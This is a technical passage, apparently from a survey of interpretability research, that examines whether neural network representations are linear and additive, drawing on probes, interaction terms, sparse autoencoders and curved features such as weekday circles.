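A linear probe can succeed even on a network that has not been trained. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt apply a classical result about networks whose activations are random functions of the input, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of an image's pixels.

The argument resembles an opinion poll. Many properties z(x) of an input x equal a weighted average over all the random functions that the network could have contained. A network with d entries contains a random sample of d such functions. A linear probe can take the same weighted average over the sample, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k properties, a probe with a total average squared error of at most ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ if

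d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

Here K is the largest value a random function can take, and R measures how hard it is to build the properties out of such functions. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of entries the formula requires. The theorem covers only properties with finite R, roughly those that vary smoothly enough. It does not specify how much labelled data is needed to find the probe.

Random features can also make the exclusive-or of two attributes linearly decodable. So if a probe decodes it from a wide layer, that doesn't show that training created a separate direction for it.

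The theorem describes very wide networks, and real ones may not be wide enough for it to matter. That is why Kutluozen and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones of the same size. They also define a much stricter standard than decodability, the "linear world model", in which

h = Wz + μ + residual,

where z lists the features, μ is a constant, and the residual is uncorrelated with z and has little variance compared with Wz. The features then have to account for most of the variation in h, as well as being readable from it.

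### Predicting the activations from the features

An ordinary probe predicts the features from h. Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear model predicts h from the features:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where E is the average over inputs and W and μ are the best-fitting values. The result is the share of the total variance of h that a sum of separate contributions from the listed features can account for. It can be low even when an ordinary probe is perfect. Suppose a vector has two entries that store two features exactly and 98 unrelated entries with the same variance. A probe recovers both features without error, but reverse predictivity is only 2/100, or 0.02.

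Reverse predictivity is more sensitive to addition than probe accuracy is. If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, it is 1 for code A and 0.91 for code B, and the missing 0.09 comes entirely from the interaction term. For code C it is 0.5, because neither tense nor the question attribute helps a linear model predict the entry that holds their exclusive-or.

A low reverse predictivity can mean that the features don't add, or that the network represents many other things as well. If we add a third entry to code A, equal to 3c for an unrelated yes-or-no attribute c that is equally often 0 and 1, the code remains linear and every feature still has its own entry. But the third entry holds most of the variance, so reverse predictivity for tense and question falls to 0.18.

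Kutluozen and colleagues also measure where in h the listed features have their effect. The principal components of a set of activation vectors are the directions along which they vary most, in descending order. Spectral concentration, SC, takes as many leading components as there are independent features, r, and rescales each to the same variance. It is the reverse predictivity of the result, which works out as

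SC = (ρ₁ + … + ρᵣ) / r,

where ρᵢ is the share of the variance in component i that a linear function of the features explains. In code B, the leading component runs from questions to statements and has a share of 0.9. The second component is tense alone and has a share of 1, so SC is 0.95.

The third diagnostic is a transfer test. All three values should be close to their maximum in a linear world model, but high values don't prove that the network is one.

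### Equal probes, different codes

Kutluozen and colleagues tried the diagnostics on a simulation in which two numbers determine everything about the input. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled the numbers, and a small non-linear network processed the result. They trained some networks so that a linear readout would recover the two numbers, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Other networks had no training. For the transfer test, they fitted probes to points near the centre of the range and tested them further out. With 1,024 entries in h, the results were:

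| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | SC | R² outside the probe's training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The usual probe score is the same in every row. In the untrained network it was already close to 1 with about 100 entries, as expected from the random-features argument.

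This simulation has no other features, so any variance missing from reverse predictivity must come from curvature or interactions. In the network trained without weight decay, the missing variance is more than a fifth of the total, and a linear probe does not measure it. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because reading a feature from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights. Penalising those weights makes the network more likely to store the features along its dominant directions.

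They then turned to DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images. To know the features in advance, they generated cartoon scenes in which 12 numbers specify the positions of four people and two animals. They made 10,000 scenes in an underwater style and another 10,000 in a Wild West style.

Linear probes recovered the positions from DINOv3's 768-entry summary vector with an average R² of 0.88. The same model with random weights reached 0.33, and tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised this to 0.66. Training made the positions much more prominent in the vector, but a linear function of them still explained only 18 per cent of its variance, compared with 2 per cent for the random model.

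In the underwater scenes, the 12 leading components contained 61 per cent of the variance, which is the most that 12 features could explain. The trained model reached 35 per cent of this maximum and the random model 5 per cent. Some of the remaining variance may come from other features whose contributions add, since the people also differed in skin tone and in the direction they faced. The experiment therefore shows that the positions don't dominate DINOv3's code, but leaves open whether their contributions add.

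Probes trained on one visual style partly worked on the other. For vectors averaged over the whole image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The position directions therefore depend partly on the style.

Reverse predictivity can fall as probe scores improve. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, ordinary R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17, perhaps because the larger models represent more things besides position. On two of three standard sets of synthetic images, training raised the probe score but lowered reverse predictivity. Results for photographs of faces were closer to those for the cartoon scenes, and trained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceiling.

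All these experiments used vision models, so they don't show what the values would be for language models. The diagnostics also penalise codes that are faithful but curved. Suppose a network stores an angle perfectly as its cosine and sine, and all angles are equally common. Reverse predictivity is about 0.30 if the researcher lists the angle itself as the feature, but 1 if the researcher lists the cosine and sine. As with Othello, the result depends on how one describes the feature. Kutluozen and colleagues found that some of their comparisons between trained and random models changed sign depending on the description.

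### When a linear code defeats a linear probe

A failed probe can also mislead, because a network may store a feature linearly without making it linearly decodable. In the earlier example, h = a + 2b stores two attributes linearly in one number, but a linear probe cannot recover both. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study how superposition can cause the same problem, particularly when familiar features occur in new combinations.

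Their simplest case stores three features in a plane, with at most two active at once. Suppose the features have strengths between 0 and 1 and the code is

h = z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0, 1) + z₃(−1, −1).

We want a probe that detects when z₁ is above 0.5. In the training data, features 1 and 3 each occur only with feature 2, never with each other. The first entry of h equals z₁ when feature 1 is active and is never positive otherwise, so a probe that checks whether this entry is above 0.5 is always correct on this data. If features 1 and 3 later occur together, the first entry becomes z₁ − z₃. With z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6, it is 0.2, so the probe misses feature 1.

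More varied training data can't fully solve this, because no linear probe works for all the combinations. Feature 1 has strength 0.6 both at (0.6, 1), where feature 2 is at full strength, and at (−0.4, −1), where feature 3 is at full strength. Halfway between these points, at (0.1, 0), feature 1 is alone and has a strength of only 0.1. Any straight boundary that puts the first two points on the "above 0.5" side must put the midpoint there as well.

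A non-linear method can still recover the information. For h = (0.2, −0.6), the only possible strengths with at most two active features are z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6. Sparse coding finds such solutions by searching for a short list of active features that reproduces h, separately for each input.

In simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83 per cent accurate on new combinations. Sparse coding reached 92 per cent when it learned the feature directions from unlabelled data, and about 97 per cent when it was given the true ones. With thousands of features, learning the directions became too difficult, and sparse coding with learned directions did worse than the linear probe. Sparse coding with the true directions still reached about 97 per cent at 10,000 features. Sparse autoencoders, which use a fixed encoder instead of a separate search, were not consistently better than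 linear probes at any size, mainly because the directions they learned were wrong.

These results make a failed transfer test weaker evidence that a code isn't additive. The tense probe fails in code B because the contributions of tense and question don't add. In the three-feature example the contributions add exactly, but the probe fails because a new combination of features produces interference that was absent from its training data. A researcher who sees only the drop in accuracy can't tell which of these happened.

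It is unclear how often superposition causes such failures in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a million features with 100 active at once would need about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, while a typical transformer has 4,096. But the estimate uses worst-case formulas by Garg and colleagues and leaves out their unknown constants.

Linear probes on the language model Gemma-2-2B averaged 95.6 per cent accuracy across eight text-classification tasks, and sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent. The difference was equally small on a smaller model, Pythia-70M. However, the test texts contained the same kinds of combinations as the training texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public natural-language benchmark that reserves some combinations for testing.

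## Testing whether features combine by addition

A probe can read two attributes perfectly even when their effects on the activation vector don't add. So to test for addition, researchers compare the activation vectors for every combination of the attributes. If the effects add, researchers can predict the vector for both attributes together from the effect of each one alone.

### The interaction term

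Let h(a, b) be the average activation vector for inputs in which two yes-or-no attributes have the values a and b. The interaction term is

I = h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0).

I is the displacement that a causes when b is 1, minus the displacement it causes when b is 0. If the attributes add, the two displacements are equal, so I is zero and the four vectors form a parallelogram. In code B, where tense (a) sets the distance from the origin and the question attribute (b) sets the angle, I is (0, 2) − (2, 0) − (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

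The length of I means little by itself, because activation vectors are much longer in some layers than in others. Researchers therefore compare it with the main effects. The main effect of a, written Mₐ, is the average vector when a is 1 minus the average vector when a is 0, and M_b is the same difference for b. If all four combinations are equally common, the variance of the four vectors splits exactly into three parts:

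‖Mₐ‖²/4 + ‖M_b‖²/4 + ‖I‖²/16.

In code B, Mₐ is (0.5, 0.5) and M_b is (−1.5, 1.5), so the parts are 0.125, 1.125 and 0.125. As shares of the total, the three toy codes compare as follows:

| | Tense | Question | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Code B | 1/11 | 9/11 | 1/11 |
| Code C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Although an additive model explains ten elevenths of the variance in code B, it poorly predicts how changing the tense affects a particular sentence, because the interaction is as large as the main effect of tense.

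The shares also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch code B by a factor of three along the direction (1, 1), the interaction's share falls from 1/11 to 1/19, because only the main effect of tense lies along that direction. But as noted earlier, changing coordinates doesn't affect whether the interaction is zero.

Real measurements are noisy because sentences with the same tense and form still differ in other ways. Suppose these differences have variance σ², and the researcher averages n sentences for each combination. Noise adds about σ²/(4n) to each of the three parts. With σ² = 1 and n = 10, the perfectly additive code A would appear to have an interaction share of about 4 per cent. One remedy is to divide the sentences into two halves, compute I separately for each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Independent noise averages out of this product, but a real interaction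 remains because it points the same way in both halves.

A study also needs to test many pairs of attributes, since tense and question form might combine by addition in a model where most other pairs don't. It also needs a baseline with shuffled labels, because a language model's activation vectors often share a large constant part. Even an additive model fitted to meaningless labels can therefore predict vectors that closely resemble the real ones.

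### Word analogies

The earliest popular test of addition used word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was about the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". This means the interaction between royalty and gender is close to zero.

Benchmarks tested the idea with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The program subtracts the vector for a from the vector for b, adds the vector for c, and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. On BATS, a larger benchmark that Anna Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016, GloVe's score fell from about 75 per cent to under 30. Kenneth Church and others have argued that the famous examples are cherry-picked.

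A correct answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction only has to be nearer to the right word than to any other. In code B, the analogy "present-tense statement is to present-tense question as past-tense statement is to what?" gives the prediction (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with all four points, so they tie. But standard implementations exclude the three items given in the analogy from the possible answers, which leaves only the past-tense question, so code B passes.

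### Predicting unseen combinations

A more careful version of the test predicts whole vectors and compares the results with those from shuffled labels. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 2,458 sentences from dialogues, labeled for 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The sentences contained 90 combinations of concepts, and the researchers averaged the sentence vectors for each combination.

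They then left out one combination, fitted a vector for each concept to the other 89, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors of its concepts. They did this for every combination, and repeated the procedure 100 times with shuffled labels. The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and true vectors, and how often the true vector was among the five nearest to the prediction.

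| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In nearest five | In nearest five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

All the differences from the shuffled-label baseline were significant (p < 0.01). Ranking the models by their gain over this baseline changes the order, since Llama has the highest cosine but the smallest gain.

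In an even clearer example, the untrained version of another model, BERT, had a cosine of 0.988 with either true or shuffled labels, because all its sentence vectors were nearly the same. Yet the right combination was among the nearest five 44 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent after two million training steps. Much of the success on this measure may therefore come from information about the words themselves, which is present even in a network with random weights.

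Guo and colleagues conclude that additive structure declines in SBERT's last layer, where the cosine drops from 0.94 to 0.78. But the cosine with shuffled labels drops further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the true labels improve the cosine most in that layer. The right combination does appear among the nearest five slightly less often, in 59 per cent of cases rather than 62.

The researchers ran the same test on other kinds of vectors. A recommendation system had learned user vectors from film ratings, and the researchers averaged these within 14 groups defined by gender and age. The additive prediction had a cosine of 0.97 with the true average. For 278 words built from a root and suffixes, such as "weightily" (weight + y + ly), the cosine was only 0.44, though still higher than for every shuffled version.

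These results show that adding concept vectors predicts much better than chance, but not that the interaction is zero. An additive model also predicts code B better than its shuffled versions, even though B's interaction isn't zero. When fitted to three of B's points, the model misses the fourth by 1.41 with the true labels and by 2.36 on average over all possible labellings. Lee and colleagues point out that a test of this kind can reject a specific null hypothesis but can't establish that a space is linear. Failures are equally hard to interpret, because, as Guo and colleagues note, a poor prediction may mean that the features don't add or that the list of concepts is incomplete or badly defined.

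### Interactions inside language models

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction directly in *Everyone Was Right*. They took words that occur both as nouns and as verbs, such as "walk", and split the average activation vector for each use into four parts: a constant, an effect of the word, an effect of its class (noun or verb), and an interaction. They did the same for nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. They tested 78 words in the first comparison and 49 in the second, using six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used the split-half method to remove noise.

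The interaction made up less than 1 per cent of the variation between these averages at the input, and it grew with depth. By the last layer it made up 10 to 24 per cent for nouns and verbs, and 5 to 9 per cent for subjects and objects. The word effect was always the largest part, at 66 to 90 per cent, while the class effect was between 4 and 10 per cent.

For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the class effect. Since there are only two classes, more than half of the average squared displacement from noun to verb was specific to the word. Adding a single estimated "verb" direction to a noun's vector would miss most of the change.

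The interaction also contained information about class. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction in two models and trained probes to tell each word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probes were 90 and 94 per cent accurate, compared with about 50 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Probes that told subjects from objects were 80 and 84 per cent accurate.

Part of the interaction may come from features missing from the list. The noun "watch" usually means a timepiece, while the verb means to look, so a model with additive features for these two senses would show an interaction between word and class. A noun's sense changes less between subject and object, which may be why the interaction is smaller there.

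The network's own computation can also produce some interaction. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class contributed additively to the scores for the next word. In networks with ordinary non-linear neurons, the interaction was still distinguishable from zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. But its median share was only about 0.6 per cent in the widest networks, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain a share of 10 per cent or more.

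A large interaction can be a sign that the network has computed something useful. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts about meetings. For example, if one meeting runs from January to March and an equally long one starts in May, the model should answer "July". They varied the three months independently and split the activations into main effects, interactions between pairs of months, and an interaction among all three.

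The gap between the first two months can't appear in any main effect, because if we fix the first month and average over every possible second month, all gaps occur equally often. A network that stores the gap as a separate feature will therefore show an interaction between the two months, even if it only adds that feature to the others. Code C shows an interaction for the same reason, since it adds an exclusive-or as a separate feature.

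Arora and colleagues tested whether an interaction represents the gap by measuring how much of its variance depends on the gap alone. The expected share for a random interaction is 0.09. In the middle layers, the interaction between the first two months far exceeded this, and subtracting it sharply reduced the model's accuracy. From about layer 18, the three-way interaction followed the correct answer in the same way. Interactions between the other pairs also followed the gaps between their months, but subtracting them barely changed accuracy.

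This is a good way to deal with redescription, because the researchers named the extra feature and measured how much of the interaction it explained. In other cases there may be little interaction to explain. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to the effects of tasks and tokens on a transformer's activations and reports that their interaction is small.

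### Which colour goes with which shape?

A network that only added features would lose some information. If it represents a red triangle and a blue square as

red + triangle + blue + square,

the result is the same as for a blue triangle and a red square. Working out which features belong together is known as the binding problem. One solution is the code with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. Olah points out that it can represent any set of coloured shapes at once, but it needs a new feature for every combination.

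*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys other solutions. The table shows which of them keep the two properties discussed here.

| Mechanism | How it combines x and y | Decomposable? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots | Ax + By, with a different matrix for each slot | Yes | Yes, if "red in slot 1" is a feature |
| Pointers | x + Ap, where p is the position of y in the text | Yes | Yes |
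| Shared labels | x and y stay at separate positions and carry similar label vectors | Only by comparing positions | Yes, if the network adds the label to the content |
| Outer products | xyᵀ, compressed to the length of h | Yes, for a single pair | No |
| Binary codes | Exclusive-or of x with a reordered y | No | No |

In the slot mechanism, let x = red + triangle and y = blue + square. Swapping the colours changes the activation vector by (A − B)(blue − red), so the two scenes have different vectors as long as A and B map blue − red to different vectors. But "red" has no single direction, because it contributes A·red in one slot and B·red in the other. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". A researcher who tested colour and slot as separate attributes would find an interaction, even though the code is linear in features such as "red in slot 1".

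An outer product multiplies every entry of x by every entry of y. Suppose x represents an object's colour and y its shape. If the colour vector changes from x₀ to x₁ and the shape vector from y₀ to y₁, the interaction term is

(x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀)ᵀ,

which isn't zero for any real change in both, unless the compression happens to remove it. The contributions of separate objects still add. One can also make the code linear by treating every pair as a feature, but m features then become m² pairs. Many pairs may be too rare to find. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest "inspiring architecture" as an example, since both parts are common enough to find but the combination may not be.

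Binary codes have the same problem as code C. The meaning of each entry in x flips depending on the matching entry in the reordered y, so neither can be read without knowing the other.

The evidence from transformers mostly favours the additive mechanisms. Attention layers resemble the slot mechanism because they multiply information from other positions by a matrix and add the result to the residual stream. But attention also involves non-linear steps, and its matrices don't necessarily keep the slots apart. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found a circuit that seems to use pointers to connect an entity with information elsewhere in the text. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a subspace in which similar vectors mark words that belong together.

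A shared label is hard to detect with any method that studies one activation vector at a time. The labels might be effectively random, as long as matching words get similar ones, so a probe for a fixed meaning would find nothing.

A study of CLIP, a model that links images and text, found little sign of outer products, though there are some indications of related structures in recurrent networks. Linear probes can detect the exclusive-or of many pairs of features in language models, but this is weak evidence for binary codes because the same can happen with random features.

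### Sparse autoencoders as a test

The tests so far require a list of attributes. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list by rebuilding each activation vector as

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where c is a constant vector, the directions d come from a large learned dictionary, and only a few of the strengths z are non-zero for any input. Training minimises the squared length of the error, h − ĥ, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active directions low. Researchers usually report the error as a share of the variance of h.

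If activations are sums of a few feature directions, a large enough dictionary should reconstruct them with very little error. In practice, the error levels off as autoencoders grow. The remaining error could come from rare features that the dictionary still lacks, inaccurate feature strengths, components that are active on nearly every input, or structure that isn't additive.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from h to the error vector on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. We would expect this if the dictionary lacks some linearly decodable features, because their contributions to the error would be linear functions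 of h.

Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error. In middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active directions reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. A second autoencoder left 59 per cent of the nonlinear part's variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part. Each part hurt the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise.

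One interpretation is that the nonlinear part of an autoencoder's error probably doesn't consist of linear features that the autoencoder has yet to learn. But the error can depend nonlinearly on the activation h even when h is a sum of linear features. For instance, if an autoencoder ignores a feature below a strength of 0.5 and reproduces it exactly above that, the error rises with the feature's strength up to 0.5 and then drops to zero.

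Engels and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the encoder with a search for better strengths. The search reduced total error by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed its nonlinear part. However, the search still used the original dictionary. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, wrong dictionary directions were the main reason autoencoders failed on codes that were linear by construction.

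Engels and colleagues also ran a test that uses the length of the activation vector. If yes-or-no features have directions at right angles to each other, the squared length of h is a weighted sum of the features, so it is a linear function of h. They could predict the squared length almost perfectly with a linear function of h, and they found this reassuring for the linear hypothesis. But code B passes this test exactly, because the squared length at all four of its points is 3(h₁ + h₂) − 2, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of h.

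### Why a small error is not enough

Code B also shows that an autoencoder can have zero reconstruction error even when tense and question don't add. It can rebuild all four points using only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one direction active at a time and a strength of 1 or 2. This is the alternative linear description of code B from earlier, and it doesn't show whether changing the tense has the same effect in statements and questions.

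An autoencoder can also achieve a small error by using many directions to approximate a curve. Suppose the activations lie on a circle and the autoencoder reconstructs each one from only the nearest direction, scaled to minimise the error. With 4 evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is 18 per cent of the squared radius. It falls to 5 per cent with 8 directions and 0.6 per cent with 24. A researcher who looked only at the last result might report 24 separate features where there is one continuous variable. Language models contain such curves, for example one that represents the number of characters in a line of text.

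Autoencoders do this in practice, at least in simple cases. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle. With more directions available, the autoencoders covered the circle with smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling until they had dozens of directions.

Michaud and colleagues worried that an autoencoder might use so many directions on a common curve that too few are left for rarer features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features because it used most of the rest on a single curve. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let the distance from the origin vary as well as the angle, the autoencoders stopped adding directions to the curve and the error levelled off early. Whether the error becomes very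 small or stops falling early can therefore depend on the feature's geometry.

### Separating activations into blocks

A different approach is to look for a change of coordinates that puts each attribute in its own block of entries. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, multiplied activation vectors by a learned matrix Q and divided the result into a block for one function, a block for another, and a block for everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix:

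- A permutation only reorders the entries, so it succeeds only if the functions already use different neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate or reflect the space, so it can find subspaces at right angles to each other.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space, within a limit, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

The invertible matrix is the most relevant to addition, because the other two may fail only because the features share neurons or aren't at right angles.

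For vision models, the two functions were the content of an image and its artistic style. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. Saha and colleagues found the 99 nearest neighbours of each image within each block. They then divided the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block by the corresponding share in the content block, and did the reverse for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For the model Swin-Base, the ratios were:

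| Matrix | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Style and content therefore share neurons in Swin-Base but separate well after a linear change of coordinates. Most other vision models gave similar results, although style was harder to separate in ResNets. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that vision models need orthogonal factors to handle new combinations of attributes. The gain from invertible matrices suggests that style and content in Swin-Base are not fully orthogonal.

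For language models, the functions were syntax and meaning. Permutations again separated them least, but the invertible matrix had a smaller advantage over the orthogonal one this time. One measure was the intended block's relative advantage in finding the single nearest match. For syntax, this was 0.85 with the orthogonal matrix and 0.94 with the invertible one, while for meaning it was about 0.66 with either.

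A nearest-neighbour search can't show that features combine by addition, because code B passes this test with a simple rotation. One block holds the sum of the code's two entries, which gives the tense, so nearest neighbours in that block always have the same tense. The other block holds the second entry minus the first, which is −1 or −2 for statements and 1 or 2 for questions, so nearest neighbours there are always both statements or both questions. But the value in the second block also depends on tense, and the test misses this interaction.

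Saha and colleagues used a stronger test for recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They set one block to zero while the network was running and scored the result on an index that is higher when removing each block harms its own task and spares the other. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the index was 0.00 for groups of single neurons, 0.08 for permutations, 0.37 for orthogonal matrices and 0.47 for invertible ones. This shows that the network can lose one block and still perform the other task fairly well, but not that the contents of the blocks add, because the leftover block can also contain information about both tasks, including any interaction between them.

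## Curved structures found in language models

Many of the tests above treat a feature as either present or absent. Days, numbers and lengths have many possible values, and language models often arrange these values along a curve. Whether the curve conflicts with linearity depends on how it combines with the rest of the activation vector. Suppose that

h = p(v) + r,

where v is the value, such as Tuesday, p(v) is a point on the curve, and r is the contribution of all the other features. If p(v) is the same whatever r is, the feature combines with the others by addition, however sharply the curve bends. It then conflicts only with the idea that every feature has one dimension. If the point for Tuesday moves when other features change, addition fails too. A picture of the curve doesn't tell us which is true, because researchers usually average over many contexts, or filter out the other features,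 before they draw it.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features, which no rotation and shift can split into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature combining latitude and longitude might be reducible because the two are roughly independent, and a feature combining dog breeds might be reducible because the breeds exclude one another.

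Real activations rarely satisfy such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close a set of points in a plane comes to it:

- The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, over 1,000 rotations of the plane. A value near zero suggests two independent features.
- The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band across the plane. A high value suggests that part of the feature is often inactive. On artificial data, the index was 64 per cent for a mixture and 18 per cent for an irreducible feature.

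A circle does well on both scores because, at any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no narrow band contains most of the points.

Engels and colleagues found candidates with sparse autoencoders. These tend to cover a circle with many directions, because the penalty on active directions discourages rebuilding each point from two. Since directions for neighbouring arcs are similar, they grouped directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the result.

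In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups contained the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century respectively, each arranged in order around a circle. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. When the scores were combined differently, the months fell to 105th, so the scores are more useful for narrowing a search than for deciding which features are irreducible. The search found few other interpretable features, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether the method missed others or few exist.

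The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component reflects how strongly the feature is active, which also sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. We would expect this shape if intensity scales each day's vector, because each day would then occupy a ray.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, which is about chance. A model can therefore have the circles without being able to use them for this task.

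For the two larger models, they trained a probe to map the five leading principal components at the day's position in the text onto a circle. They then replaced the original day's point with another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the model's preferred answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt with the other day. This intervention usually worked better than copying the five leading components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last position.

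Intervening in the autoencoder's plane also worked, even though Engels and colleagues found that plane without using the calendar questions. In layer 8 of Mistral, these interventions shifted the preference toward the new answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained probe. In layer 6, interventions in the autoencoder's plane still shifted it by 2.32, while those in the probe's plane had almost no effect.

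They also tried points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as it should if distance from the centre measures only intensity. On the circle, "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which is the kind of continuity Olah suggested looking for.

These experiments are good evidence that the plane encodes the day and that the models use it. They do not test addition, because the intervention removes r.

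### What a single direction leaves out

The first version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After the debate described earlier about whether a multidimensional feature is non-linear, Engels and colleagues changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear". They reject the claim that every feature lies along a line, but keep the claim that activations are sums of features.

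Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The readings along Monday's direction are then 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days, and each other day can be detected the same way along its own direction. But Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading along Monday's direction, and no other single direction puts all seven days in order, as one could if the days lay on a line.

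There is also no fixed vector for "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday is as long as the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, but their directions differ by 51 degrees. The seven steps add up to zero, so the average vector over all seven days is the same before and after the step. To move every day forward, the network has to rotate the circle instead of adding a fixed vector.

Researchers therefore disagree about whether to call these structures linear. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), the days of the week as a group may not be linear in one dimension, but each day, such as Monday, is still a linearly separable point. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) instead places curved structures outside the scope of the linear hypothesis. The first description works well for detecting a day, but it leaves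 out the order of the days, which calendar arithmetic requires.

### Curves from word statistics

Circles can form even in a model that does no arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives them from how often words occur together. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Moving every month forward by one would therefore leave the pattern almost unchanged.

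Simple word-embedding models learn the leading principal components of this table of co-occurrences. For a cyclic pattern, these are always sine and cosine waves. If a month has the angle θ on the calendar, its word vector is proportional to

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …).

The first two entries trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with time. With exponential decay, their formula makes a₂ at least half as large as a₁, so a flat picture of the circle leaves out a good deal. This fits the results of Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025). *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* includes three-dimensional plots of Mistral's representations of weekdays and months, in which the apparent circles bend substantially in the third dimension.

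Years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can recover the year by combining the waves, and more waves make it more precise. The predicted shapes closely matched simple word embeddings and the activations of a large language model. Many other words also vary with the season, so the months kept their shape even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

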